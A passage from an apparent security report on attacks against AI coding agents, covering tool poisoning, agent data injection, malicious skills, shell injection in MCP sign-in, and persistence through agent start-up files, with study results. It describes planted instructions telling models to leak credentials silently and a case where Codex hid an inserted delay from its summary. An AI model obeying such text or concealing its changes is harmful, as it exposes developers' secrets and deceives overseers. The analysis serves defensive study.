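The same model can behave differently in another harness. In a larger test, Opus 4.8 caught the registry on the same machine in 9 of 30 runs in Copilot CLI, compared with all ten in Claude Code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never caught the registry on the web in Claude Code, but caught it in all ten runs in Copilot CLI. Bagmar and Saraf credit the first result to Claude Code's pause before it runs a command and the second to Copilot's security instructions. Both explanations are plausible, but the products differ in many ways, and swapping the whole harness can't show which difference mattered.

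When models chose a malicious package, they could often have recognized it as malicious. In a further test, Sonnet 4.6 installed a malicious package from the registry on the same machine in all ten runs. When the user casually asked for a security review after the code had already run, the model identified the package every time.

One attack, a planted error message that told the agent to install an unneeded package, failed in every run against all nine combinations. The agents were evidently less likely to follow a suggestion in a program's output than the same kind of instruction in a project's own files. But this was a single scenario, and a different message might have worked.

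### Are agents worse than people?

The claim that agents choose malicious packages more often than people do is unproven, because none of the three steering studies gave human developers the same tasks. Bagmar and Saraf acknowledge the lack of a human baseline and leave the comparison to future work. They argue that using an agent removes a developer's chance to read a command and notice an odd web address. Developers do have that chance when they work without an agent, but none of the studies measured how often they use it.

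Related evidence is mixed on whether agents choose packages less safely than people. Bagmar and Saraf cite an analysis by Singla and colleagues of 117,062 dependency changes, in which agents chose versions with known security flaws in 2.46 percent of cases and people in 1.64 percent. But a known flaw doesn't make a version malicious, and agents and people may have been working on different kinds of change. Agents may well do better than people with misspelled names. Agents in the setup tests caught nearly all obvious misspellings, while Tschacher, whom Bagmar and Saraf also cite, recorded 45,334 installations of deliberately misspelled packages in two weeks, long before coding agents existed. However, Tschacher's count doesn't include people who typed the names correctly, so it can't provide a human error rate.

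An attacker can predict the package names a model invents much more easily than the names a developer misremembers, which matters even if agents make fewer mistakes overall. The attacker can query the model in advance to learn which wrong names it tends to produce, and the same model may then give one of those names to thousands of users.

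## How does a tool's output become a command?

A tool returns text, which does nothing until something acts on it. Often the model does, by reading a hostile sentence and requesting a shell command that the harness then runs. Ordinary software can also act on the text. For example, the client, the part of the harness that connects to MCP servers, handles some of a server's replies itself. If it carelessly pastes a reply into a shell command, the server's text runs on the developer's machine. Because the model plays no part in this, even a model that resisted every manipulation wouldn't prevent it.

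Suppose the online shop's agent looks up shipping rates through a delivery company's remote MCP server. The server sends descriptions of its tools, the result of each call and, when the developer signs in, the address of a login page. An attacker who takes over the server can put hostile content in the descriptions and results to manipulate the model, and in the login address to exploit the client.

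### Hostile tool descriptions

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing the AI Agent* that the model treats an MCP server's tool descriptions as trusted context. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs described an attack that exploits this by hiding instructions in a description, and named it tool poisoning. The shipping tool's description might include an instruction to copy the project's settings file into a "notes" field with every request. When the developer asks for a shipping rate, the model fills in the fields as described and the server receives the file, without the attacker needing to run any code on the developer's machine.

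A poisoned tool can do harm even if the agent never calls it. Descriptions from all connected servers share one prompt, so one server's description can include instructions for using another's tools. Yang and colleagues list this variant as tool shadowing. The delivery company's description might claim that all release announcements must also go to a certain address, and the model might obey when using the shop's email tool. The email server would still be working correctly, and its logs would contain an ordinary request to send a message.

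In a "rug pull", the server changes a tool's description after the user has approved it. A remote server can do this without any update on the user's machine. A client could store a hash of the approved descriptions, much as a lockfile does for packages, and ask the user to approve them again if they change. But this wouldn't reveal a change in what a remote tool does, because its code runs on someone else's machine.

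### Hostile results and error messages

Only people who control a server can change its tool descriptions, but many more people can influence its results. A legitimate server for reading bug reports returns whatever strangers have written in them. If a stranger comments that a certain command fixes the failing test, the agent has a reason to take the comment seriously, because the developer asked it to find a fix.

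Error messages are similar, since they often include a command that solves the problem. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) of 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI systems, demonstrate this with a repository containing ordinary setup notes and a Python package that must be initialised before use. When they asked Claude Code to get the project running, it installed the requirements, tried to use the package and received an error message containing the initialisation command, which it ran. That command started a setup script, which fetched a supposed setting from an internet record the attacker controlled and executed it. The attacker then had remote control of the developer's account, while the terminal showed only two routine lines about setup.

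The final command wasn't in the repository, so neither Claude Code nor a human reviewer could have read it there. The attacker could also change it at any time without changing the repository. But the setup script visibly executed whatever it downloaded, and a reviewer or a scanner could treat that as a warning sign, so Hall and Engelbrecht go too far when they conclude that no scanner would ever catch the attack.

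They present the case as prompt injection, but it differs from a CV with a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. The developer wanted the project set up, and a person following the same notes would probably have typed the same command. Claude Code was still carrying out its user's request when it ran unfamiliar code with the developer's privileges, and that code did the damage. Training a model to ignore instructions that conflict with the user's wishes may not help much, because there was no obvious conflict here.

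The demonstration worked, but Hall and Engelbrecht give no success rate. In Bagmar and Saraf's tests, a planted error message failed in every run. That message called for a package the project didn't need, while 0DIN's referred to the project's setup command, which was also in the notes. That difference could explain the results, but nobody has tested the two kinds of message side by side.

### When outside text passes for trusted data

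A careful developer might tell an agent to follow suggestions only from a project's maintainers. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker can get around this rule without giving the model any new instruction.

A tool's result usually mixes data of different reliability. In a bug report comment, for example, the service supplies the author's name and role, while the author supplies the text. The agent can reasonably trust the name but not the text. In Agent Data Injection, the attacker writes a comment whose text imitates the layout of the tool's output. Part of the text then looks to the model like a second comment from a maintainer. The model still works on the user's task, but with false information about who wrote what.

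In this attack, the model mistakes outside text for trusted data, not for an instruction. A defence that only separates instructions from data can miss it, because the forged author name and the genuine one are both data.

An imitation of a boundary marker doesn't have to be exact. Ordinary software recognises the boundaries in structured data by strict rules, so programmers can escape characters in untrusted text to prevent them from being read as boundaries. A model interprets boundaries by likelihood, so it may accept an approximate copy, even one that has been escaped.

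Choi and colleagues demonstrated three attacks on real products:

| Products | What the attacker supplied | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI | A comment on a bug report that appeared to include a maintainer's advice | Ran the attacker's command on the developer's machine |
| Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI | A description of a proposed code change that appeared to include the result of a review step | Merged the malicious change without reading its code |
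| Claude in Chrome, Antigravity, Nanobrowser | A product review that appeared to include a button | Clicked a different button, such as one for buying the product |

Without the forged author, the coding agents generally refused commands from strangers when the user had asked for a maintainer's fix. With it, they were applying the right rule to false information about who had written the command.

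Asking the user for approval didn't reliably help. By default, all three coding agents ask before running a shell command, but they display the model's reasoning, which described the command as a maintainer's fix. A developer who trusted that explanation would probably approve the command. Claude in Chrome asked before clicking but didn't identify the element it was about to click.

The attack failed against ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, because Atlas labels page elements with random codes. The other web agents number them in order, so an attacker can predict a particular button's number. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the researchers' reports.

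### How often the attacks work

Choi and colleagues first tested six models from the second half of 2025 without any agent software. The models answered simple questions about tool results, such as who wrote the first comment, while the attacker tried to make them return a forged answer. With records from services such as email and GitHub, the attacks succeeded in 31 to 43 percent of cases, depending on the model. With web page elements, the success rate ranged from 33 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to 100 percent for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini.

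Removing every character that might imitate a boundary reduced the attack's success rate on service records to 3 percent or less. But it also damaged web addresses and file paths, and the models' accuracy without an attack fell from 81–85 percent to 68–72 percent.

The researchers then tested a complete agent in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and personal tasks, such as handling email, making bank payments and planning trips. They used 96 ordinary tasks, 935 existing attacks meant to give the agent new instructions, and 108 new data injection attacks. The agent ran on GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, so the results don't cover models from 2026.

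Without any added defence, the instruction attacks succeeded in 0.2 percent of cases and the data injection attacks in 49.1 percent. The agent completed 86.5 percent of ordinary tasks when it was not under attack. The table gives the success rate of data injection attacks and the completion rate for ordinary tasks under three of the defences the researchers added.

| Added defence | Successful data injection attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
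|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random codes in the names of data fields | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent, which limits tool calls by policy | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL in its strict setting, which tracks where data came from | 0% | 36.5% |

CaMeL's strict setting stopped every data injection attack, but the agent completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks. The random codes protected individual fields, such as an author's name. They didn't stop an attacker from inserting a fake payment into a list that the agent totaled, because the agent included the payment even though its code was wrong.

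Filters that look for suspicious instructions did badly. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a model that screens incoming text, detected none of the 108 data injection attacks and about a third of the instruction attacks. AlignmentCheck, which compares the agent's actions with the user's request, let 94 of the data injection attacks through. It flagged the other 14 for human review, but its stated reason was correct for only one of them.

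The 0.2 percent figure is weak evidence about an attacker who keeps trying, because it was measured against a fixed set of attacks. Those attacks came from an existing benchmark, so model developers may have trained against similar ones. Wang and colleagues, who refined their wording after failed attempts, succeeded far more often against Claude Code. However, they put their instructions in a rule file, which an agent has more reason to obey than a tool result, so the results aren't directly comparable.

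The data injection figures have the same limitation. Choi and colleagues used one set of 108 attacks against all the defences and don't describe adapting it to any of them, so a determined attacker might do better. In a separate test of the six models, they did include an attacker who guessed the random codes. A correct guess restored the success rate on web page elements to between 60 and 100 percent, while the rate on service records stayed at 3 percent or less. None of the simulated tasks involved writing software, so the rates for coding agents could differ.

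### When the client runs the server's reply

Many remote MCP servers require the developer to sign in, often through OAuth, a standard that lets people authorise a program in their browser without giving it their password. The server supplies the address of the login page, and the client opens it in the browser. If the client does this with a shell command and inserts the address without marking it as plain data, the shell may run part of the address as a separate command.

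This happened in mcp-remote, a program that connects MCP clients to remote servers. Zealynx's *mcp-remote OAuth shell injection (CVE-2025-6514)* describes how a malicious login address could run a command while mcp-remote was setting up the connection. The flaw became public in July 2025 and is listed in CVE, a public catalogue of security flaws that scanners use to recognise vulnerable versions.

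More than a year later, the security company Pillar Security disclosed nearly the same flaw in the coding agent OpenCode. According to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026), the flaw affected versions 1.0.137 to 1.18.32 on Windows, including the Linux environment that runs inside Windows. OpenCode passed the login address to a helper package, which inserted it into a command for PowerShell, a Windows shell. A malicious address could run a command with the developer's access. The attack didn't work on macOS or ordinary Linux, where OpenCode opened the browser without passing the address through a shell.

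The developer had to start the sign-in; adding the server or opening a session wasn't enough. Once the sign-in began, the command could run without further consent. The client started the command itself, so an approval prompt for the model's tool calls wouldn't have appeared, and a sandbox that covers only the agent's shell tool wouldn't have contained the command.

Unlike prompt injection, this kind of flaw has a complete fix. The client can start the browser directly and pass the address as a separate value, so that no shell interprets it. Parameterised queries protect databases in the same way. Checking that the address begins with "https" isn't enough, because a malicious address can too. OpenCode added such a check, but it closed the hole by updating the helper package to a version that handles the address safely. The package's developers had already fixed the problem, which was reported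 in 2023, but OpenCode was still using an older release.

Other clients have had similar sign-in problems. Veria Labs' *From MCP to Shell* (2025) reports that connecting Claude Code or Gemini CLI to a malicious server could give an attacker control of the user's computer. This was again because the clients trusted the login address the server supplied. Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* reports sign-in flaws in many MCP clients, including Gemini CLI, the code editor VS Code and the coding tool Windsurf. These flaws received four CVE numbers.

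OpenCode had another flaw, in the last step of signing in, when the browser returns to a page on the developer's own machine. rucnyz explains that OpenCode inserted the server's error message into that page without treating it as plain text. A malicious server could use the message to run code in the browser, and that code could then tell OpenCode to execute shell commands. The same mistake can occur wherever software inserts outside text into something a machine will execute, including when a harness fills in a skill's arguments.

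### Should a client trust a server the user has chosen?

Pillar reported the login-address flaw to Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, on August 29, 2026. Anomaly fixed it on September 28 in version 1.18.33, but described the change as a reorganisation of the code that opens the browser. It did not request a CVE number or publish a security advisory. It considered malicious MCP servers to be outside its threat model, the set of attacks it commits to defending against. OpenCode's security policy describes user-configured servers as "outside our trust boundary".

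Pillar asked Anomaly to reconsider and request a CVE number. Pillar published its findings on October 19. It warned that scanners and dependency alerts won't identify the affected installations, so companies may not know they need to update (Poireault, 2026, *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw*). A developer can still find out by checking the installed version.

Anomaly's view makes sense for a local MCP server, which is a program the client starts on the developer's machine. A malicious one already runs with the developer's privileges and doesn't need a flaw in OpenCode. But a remote server normally only exchanges messages with the client. The shop's developer might accept that the delivery company could send a wrong shipping rate, but not expect it to be able to read the developer's files. The developer may also keep trusting the server after someone else takes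 it over or buys its expired domain name.

Pillar proposed a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. That seems high, since the attacker must control a server the developer has added, and the developer must start a sign-in on Windows. But Anomaly could have disputed the score and still published an advisory. It had published advisories for other OpenCode flaws that year, and the almost identical flaw in mcp-remote had received a CVE number.

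Anthropic has taken a similar position on local servers. To start one, a client runs a command from its settings, so anyone who can change those settings can choose the command. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* reports that OX Security considered this a flaw in MCP itself. Anthropic disagreed because the user has to approve the change to the settings file. It later advised developers to use such connections cautiously.

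That defence is stronger than Anomaly's, because someone who configures a local server is knowingly choosing a program to run. But users may know very little about what they are approving. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* points out that a setting that starts a malicious server from a registry package can look exactly like one for a legitimate server, because the harmful code is in the package. And on a shared service, the person who enters the command may not own the machine that runs it. OX Security found that GPT Researcher, a research agent that let users enter the command for a custom MCP server, ran that command on its host machine even when the server failed to launch.

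## What risks come with agent skills?

A skill combines the risks of a package with those of a tool description, because it can contain both code for the machine to run and instructions for the model to follow. Its author may have planted something harmful, or may have made an ordinary programming mistake that an attacker can exploit by getting the agent to read the right text.

### What a skill contains

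Suppose the online shop's developer installs a skill for estimating delivery times. The skill is a folder with a file named SKILL.md, which gives a name and a short description, followed by instructions. The folder may also contain scripts, reference documents, a list of the packages the scripts need and an installation script.

*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that harnesses such as Claude Code don't run a skill's installation script automatically. When the agent uses the skill, it loads the full SKILL.md, where the model might find a usage line such as `python3 scripts/estimate.py <city>`. The model replaces `<city>` with a city from the user's request or an order, and the harness runs the resulting command with the user's privileges.

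SKILL.md is both a manual and a source of commands. If it recommends installing a map package before first use, an agent may do so straight away, without considering the advice as a person could. As with a README, the model can't treat every such recommendation as suspicious.

A skill can do harm without any code. Li and colleagues found executable code in only 44.3 percent of the skills on ClawHub, the largest public skill registry. They also cite a study that found 84.2 percent of malicious behaviour in SKILL.md rather than in code. Liu and colleagues steered models to an attacker's package using only the text of skills.

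### Malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub distributes skills for OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that people run on their own machines. In late January 2026, attackers began uploading malicious skills disguised as cryptocurrency bots and productivity tools. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reports that anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish on ClawHub. Most of the malicious skills relied on a fake prerequisite. According to The Hacker News (2026), 335 of them used a fake prerequisite to install Atomic Stealer, a program that steals data from Macs.

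Published counts of the malicious skills range from 341 to 1,184. The security company Koi Security audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, about 12 percent. Secure Blink dates the audit to February 1 and 2. VPN Central reports that by February 5 researchers had linked 1,184 malicious packages to 12 accounts, one of which had uploaded 677. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites Cisco for a count of more than 800 skills, or roughly 20 percent of the registry. *SkillGate* (2026) gives the same percentage for the 1,184.

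The two 20 percent figures imply different totals, about 4,000 skills if 800 were a fifth of ClawHub and nearly 6,000 if 1,184 were, so they can't describe the registry at the same moment. Both could be right, because the registry was growing fast and had 48,682 skills by March. They may also count different things, since Koi counted skills listed at one moment, while a count of everything linked to certain accounts may include packages that ClawHub had already removed. Koi's figure is the easiest to interpret because it has a date and a complete denominator.

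These percentages don't show how common malicious authors are, because a few accounts uploaded most of the skills. Larger collections give a much lower share. *SKILLLITE* cites a study of 98,380 skills from public registries that confirmed malicious behaviour in 157, or 0.16 percent. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (Saha, Faghih and Feizi, 2026) mentions reports of up to 47 percent on ClawHub, but that figure also includes skills that only have security issues.

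The attacks continued after February. In June, the EU's computer emergency team described a skill called "DeepSeek-Claw", which tricked developers and agents into running malicious installation steps.

### How a malicious skill gets found and chosen

A malicious skill does nothing until somebody installs it. Saha and colleagues used 100 popular ClawHub skills for email, travel, tax, health and writing prompts to test whether changes to SKILL.md alone could make installation more likely. They tested the effects on search, skill selection and registry review separately.

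Registries often search with an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that a program can measure how similar the texts are. The researchers added about 20 tokens to each skill, chosen to bring it closer to a search term such as "travel". With an OpenAI embedding model, the altered skill scored higher than the original in 86 percent of cases. Against the 20 leading skills in its category, it reached the top ten in 80 percent of cases. ClawHub also takes downloads into account. In a ranking that imitated this, an altered skill with an average number of downloads still won 74 percent of the time.

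In one experiment, an agent called Hermes received a task and two skills that worked identically. One skill's description had an extra sentence, such as a claim that it was trustworthy or actively maintained. Across GPT-5 and three other models, the agent chose that skill 77.6 percent of the time on average, compared with about half the time if it had ignored such claims. Nobody has yet run the equivalent experiment with packages, so this is the best available evidence that an attacker can attract agents with wording alone.

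To test registry review, the researchers wrote 94 malicious variants of harmless skills and submitted them to their own copy of a ClawHub-style review process. Between 36.5 and 100 percent of the variants were not blocked, depending on how the malicious instruction was disguised. About 32 percent were not blocked even with no disguise, so the least effective disguise hardly helped. The process flagged every undisguised variant, but it blocks only skills it considers malicious and leaves suspicious ones available with a warning. Blocking suspicious skills too would have stopped all the undisguised variants without any improvement in detection.

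The researchers never uploaded the malicious variants or combined the three steps into one attack, so their results don't show how often a malicious skill would get from publication to a user's machine.

### What agents do with a malicious skill

Once an agent has loaded a malicious skill, reported attack success rates range from 2 to 96 percent, largely because researchers define success differently.

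*Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest rates. The researchers took 471 harmful Linux commands from a library for testing security systems and had six models describe each one as a routine development step. This produced 2,826 skills, each presenting its command as required preparation. The researchers then asked two agents to build a small web app, with every action approved in advance. Over 5,629 completed runs, Gemini CLI with Gemini 3 Flash complied in 95.5 to 96.1 percent of its runs, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-Coder-Plus in 71.6 to 74.0 percent. Which model had written the description made little difference.

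"Complied" here means that the agent said it would run the command or had already run it. The researchers confirmed that a command had run in only one of the 5,629 runs. They attribute this to the 120-second limit per run and a restrictive sandbox. That is plausible, but the experiment still measured stated compliance rather than damage.

The figure for Qwen Code is also less certain than its narrow range suggests, because the three small models that judged the transcripts gave estimates from 22 to 95 percent. One of the researchers labelled a sample without seeing those judgements and got 70.9 percent, which supports the majority verdict.

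Yang and colleagues consider their rates a lower bound, since real attackers could use subtler methods. That is doubtful, because the user's request told the agents to read every file in the directory, review the available skills and carry out the "necessary steps". A developer who asks for a small change gives the agent much less reason to run a preparation step. The finding about why attacks failed is more robust. The agents explicitly recognised a threat in just 2 percent of all runs, and in more than half of the runs where Qwen Code didn't comply, it never mentioned the step.

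Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, tracked whether the harmful code ran. Their attack, PoisonedSkills, puts malicious lines in a code example or settings template in the skill's documentation. The agent copies them while doing its task, even though the attack doesn't tell it to do anything. With help from Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers produced 1,070 skills from 81 handwritten ones. They tested each one on eight combinations of agent and model, each time asking the agent to use the skill to process a file.

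| Agent and model | Wrote the harmful code but didn't run it | Ran it | Technical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 11.1% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Code, GLM-4.7 | 14.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| Claude Code, MiniMax-M2.5 | 7.2% | 13.3% | 1.5% |
| OpenHands, Sonnet 4.6 | 11.2% | 10.7% | 12.6% |
| OpenHands, GLM-4.7 | 6.4% | 27.1% | 10.1% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 1.5% | 25.5% | 64.5% |
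| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 3.8% | 61.0% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.8% | 4.2% | 6.5% |

The paper's headline range of 11.6 to 33.5 percent comes from adding the first two columns. Technical failures count as unsuccessful attacks, which makes two of the combinations look safer than they were. For example, MiniMax-M2.5 in OpenHands ran the harmful code in 72 percent of the runs without a technical failure.

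Attacks on Gemini CLI succeeded 96 percent of the time in one study and 4 percent in the other. The studies used different Gemini models and different attacks, and only one required the code to run. Qu and colleagues also tried explicit instructions on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, and none of the 1,070 attempts succeeded. The other study tested two agents, neither of them Claude Code, so its 96 percent rate for explicit instructions is weak evidence about how Claude Code would respond.

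Qu and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.6 ran the harmful code more than four times as often in the OpenHands harness as in Claude Code. This doesn't support their conclusion that a well-trained model makes the harness's own protections nearly redundant. Only five of the attacks that succeeded in OpenHands were ones the model had refused in Claude Code, but it matters to a user that the code ran, whether or not the model would have refused it elsewhere.

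Only one skill led all three models in Claude Code to run its code. It added an attacker's registry to the settings of Python's package installer, and the models treated this as ordinary setup. Bagmar and Saraf's agents also often missed a wrong source.

The researchers reported four problems to the makers of these agents, two of whom released fixes. OpenHands added a warning to its standing instructions that repository content is untrusted. The model then refused all three attacks that had previously worked, but three cases are too few to show how much such a warning helps in general.

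### Mistakes by honest authors

Li and colleagues studied skills that are not malicious but have security flaws. In their scenario, the attacker can't change the skill and controls only something the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The researchers copied all of ClawHub in March 2026, with 48,682 skills from 17,130 authors, and looked for five points at which a skill exposes its user to attack.

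| Exposure point | What can go wrong | What the study found |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | The skill uses a package version with a known flaw | 1,555 skills |
| The skill's own code | A script executes part of its input as code | 315 confirmed skills |
| Install instructions | The model follows a risky command in SKILL.md | About 910 skills |
| Printed credentials | A script prints a secret, which enters the prompt | 22 confirmed skills, with signs of about 125 more |
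| The agent's shell | The shell executes part of an argument before the skill starts | The usual route in tests with a live agent |

Automated tools flagged possible flaws, and the researchers reviewed 3,428 flagged cases by hand. They then attacked 40 of the flagged cases in a sandbox and tested 200 other flagged skills with a live agent.

Dependencies produced the most alarming number but posed very little danger. Most skills declare no dependencies. Among the 3,128 skills whose dependencies the researchers could match to exact versions, 49.6 percent used at least one with a known flaw. In 78.3 percent of those cases, at least one flaw was already public when the skill was published. Six months later, skill authors had upgraded or removed the vulnerable dependency for only 1.7 percent of the warnings.

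But an attacker can exploit such a flaw only if text from the agent reaches the vulnerable function. That was possible in 47 of the 1,555 affected skills, or 3.0 percent. Many skills never load the flawed package, and others load it but don't use the vulnerable part. Three sandbox cases, for instance, involved a flaw in an image package function that none of the skills called. None of the 14 dependency flaws in the sandbox test led to a successful attack.

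Flaws in a skill's own code are rarer but much easier to exploit. One ClawHub skill sends excerpts from an e-book to a model, asks it to write a function that finds the chapters, and runs whatever code the model returns. An instruction hidden in the book could therefore put harmful code into that function. In the sandbox, attacks succeeded against 21 of 22 such coding flaws. However, the researchers chose these cases to cover different types of flaw. They also sent the hostile input directly to the skill, so the tests don't measure how often an agent would deliver it.

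### When the shell reads the argument first

The fifth exposure point requires no flaw in the skill. Suppose a customer of the online shop enters `$(date +%Y)` as the city in an order. Common shells run the command inside `$(...)` and replace the expression with its output. Here, the command only prints the current year.

The agent copies the supposed city into the skill's usage line and requests this command:

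`python3 scripts/estimate.py $(date +%Y)`

The shell reads the whole line before it starts Python. It runs `date +%Y`, puts the result, 2026, into the line, and then starts the script, which receives "2026" and reports an unknown city. The customer's text has run as a command on the developer's machine. A check inside the script couldn't have prevented this, because the script never received the original text. Double quotes around the city wouldn't have helped either, because the shell still expands the expression inside them.

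A harness can avoid the problem by starting the program directly. It then passes the operating system a list of separate values:

`["python3", "scripts/estimate.py", "$(date +%Y)"]`

No shell reads this list, so the dollar sign has no special meaning. The script receives exactly what the customer typed and can reject it as an unknown city. OpenCode's login address needed the same kind of fix.

This doesn't fix a skill that makes the same mistake in its own code. If estimate.py put the city into its own shell command, the shell would run the customer's text.

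### What happened with a live agent

Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a shell tool and had it use 200 of the flagged skills on content containing a harmless test command. In some trials, the content also told the agent to pass the text on unchanged. The test command ran with 97 of the skills (48.5 percent). With 95 of these, the agent put the text into its command line without quotation marks, so its own shell ran the test command before the skill started. More than half of the 97 skills had no confirmed flaw in their code.

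The researchers then repeated the 97 successful attacks with the shell tool, where 92 (94.8 percent) worked again, and with a tool that started programs directly and refused to start a shell, where 10 (10.3 percent) did. In those 10 cases, or 5.0 percent of the original 200, the text reached a real flaw in the skill. The true share may be somewhat higher, because another 18 skills lacked a package they needed and the researchers didn't run them again.

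Changing how the harness starts skills prevented most of the attacks without repairing any skills. But the test tool ruled out using the shell, which a coding agent needs for other work. A harness that offers both the tool and a shell would have to keep the agent from using the shell for skills.

The 48.5 percent figure comes from a sample that included only skills in which the automated tools had found a possible flaw in Python or JavaScript code, and every trial included hostile content. It therefore doesn't mean that half the skills on ClawHub are exploitable. ClawHub's rates also may not apply to other registries.

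GPT-4o-mini is also a small model from 2024, and current coding agents use much stronger ones. In a small pilot with five skills, the larger GPT-4o refused to pass on text that was recognisably code, even when the content told it to, but it still let through values that looked like ordinary arguments. A stronger model would probably lower the rate, but the researchers didn't test any that current coding agents use, so we don't know by how much.

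## How can files left behind take over the next session?

When a coding session ends, the files it changed stay on disk, and the next session starts by loading some of them. An attacker who gets code to run or misleads an agent just once can change one of these files and gain control again days later, even if the user has removed the malicious package.

### What an agent loads at start-up

Some start-up files contain text for the model, and others contain commands for the harness, the software around the model. Google Cloud similarly distinguishes project files that instruct from those that execute. The model may refuse a suspicious instruction, but the harness runs a configured command without first passing it to the model.

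| Kind of file | Example | What acts on it | What the user has to approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md, Cursor's project rules | The model reads them and may propose commands | At most the folder as a whole, then any commands that need approval |
| Hooks | A command that Claude Code or Gemini CLI runs when a session starts | The harness runs the command | The folder as a whole; in Codex, also the hook |
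| Local MCP server definitions | An entry in a project's settings that names a program to start | The harness starts the program | Usually the folder as a whole; Gemini CLI lists the servers by name |
| Editor tasks | A VS Code task that runs when the folder opens | The editor runs the command | The folder as a whole |

Trusting a folder can therefore permit several things with one answer. According to Datadog Security Labs, Codex starts a trusted project's MCP servers before its hooks, and only the hooks get a second review. An attacker can avoid that review by defining an MCP server instead of a hook.

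Agents often load rule files without a separate approval prompt. According to Snowflake's *Instruction files*, its desktop agent looks for files that include CLAUDE.md and Cursor's rule files, so a file planted for one product can influence another. Codex has a non-interactive mode, in which nobody is there to question a proposed command. Waizman (2026), in *OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md*, found that in this mode Codex carried out hostile instructions from AGENTS.md before starting on the user's request.

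Most of these tools also keep settings in the developer's home folder that apply to every project. A hostile entry there affects everything that developer works on, whereas the same entry in the online shop's settings affects people who work on the shop.

### From one write to a later session

Suppose the shop's agent runs in a sandbox that lets it change files only in the project folder. The new date package contains malicious code, which runs during the tests and adds an editor task to the project. The next morning the developer opens the project in VS Code, outside the sandbox. Because the developer has already trusted the folder, VS Code runs the task with full access to the developer's account. The sandbox enforced its limits, but they didn't apply to VS Code.

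A misled agent can produce the same result without any malicious package. If a comment on a bug report leads the model to add a supposedly helpful MCP server to the project's settings, the harness starts that server in the next session. The comment is no longer in the prompt by then, so the model can't re-evaluate it.

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* tested a shorter version of this sequence within a single task. NVIDIA's security team wrote a malicious Go package, included it in a small project, and asked Codex to change the program's greeting. Codex worked in a new, isolated environment without internet access. During the build, the package wrote an AGENTS.md file with an instruction to add a five-minute pause to the program and not mention it. Codex followed the instruction and also added a comment asking other models to leave the pause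 out of their summaries.

OpenAI replied that this didn't significantly increase the risk beyond that of any compromised dependency. That is partly right, since the package was already running code and could have inserted the pause itself. But an unexplained edit by a package is easier to question than one the agent submits as its own work and omits from its description. The file also lets code that ran in an isolated environment lead to a change that a person may accept into the real project.

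### SANDWORM_MODE

In February 2026, attackers used npm packages to alter coding agents' settings on developers' machines. SecurityWeek's *New ‘Sandworm_Mode’ Supply Chain Attack Hits NPM* reports that Socket discovered the campaign, which consisted of 19 packages published under two aliases. Several package names were misspellings of well-known ones, such as "suport-color" for supports-color.

In *SANDWORM_MODE*, an analysis for Endor Labs, Raj (2026) found that the malicious code in suport-color starts when a program imports the package, so blocking install scripts wouldn't have stopped it. The code first collects credentials, then waits before unpacking a second stage. This stage writes a small MCP server to the developer's home folder and adds it, beside the legitimate servers, to any settings it finds for Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Cursor, Continue and Windsurf.

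From then on, the tools start the server automatically. Every tool description the server supplies includes an instruction to read private keys and cloud credentials, pass them along in a field called "context" and say nothing to the user. This is the tool poisoning that Invariant Labs described in 2025, except that here the developer never chose the server.

Raj found that the server saved whatever it received to a local file, but found no code in either stage that sent the file anywhere. The feature may have been unfinished, or the attackers may have planned to collect the file later with another program. Other parts of the malware did send stolen credentials to the attackers, but the analysis doesn't show that any model followed the instructions or that the attackers obtained any secrets through the MCP server.

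The malware also changed the template that Git, the standard program for tracking code changes, copies into each new repository on the machine. The altered template contains hooks, scripts that run when the developer records or uploads a change. They put the malicious dependency back if someone has removed it, and send out any npm tokens they find. npm has taken down all 19 packages, but that doesn't repair the settings or the template on a machine that has already run one of them.

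### Miasma

Miasma, a worm related to Shai-Hulud, spread directly through start-up files. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes two parallel attacks on June 3, 2026. In one, the worm published more than 286 malicious versions of 57 npm packages. In the other, it added files to GitHub repositories, so nobody had to install anything. (Robert's list gives the same npm figures for the Mastra attack of June 17, but SafeDep and Dataminr both attribute them to Miasma.)

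One of these repositories was mantine-datatable, a library for displaying tables. The commit's description mentioned a dependency update, but the commit actually added the worm and five ways to start it:

- Claude Code and Gemini CLI each got a hook that ran the worm at the start of a session.
- VS Code got a task that ran it when the folder opened.
- The project's test command now ran it too.
- Cursor got a rule asking the model to run it as part of the project's setup.

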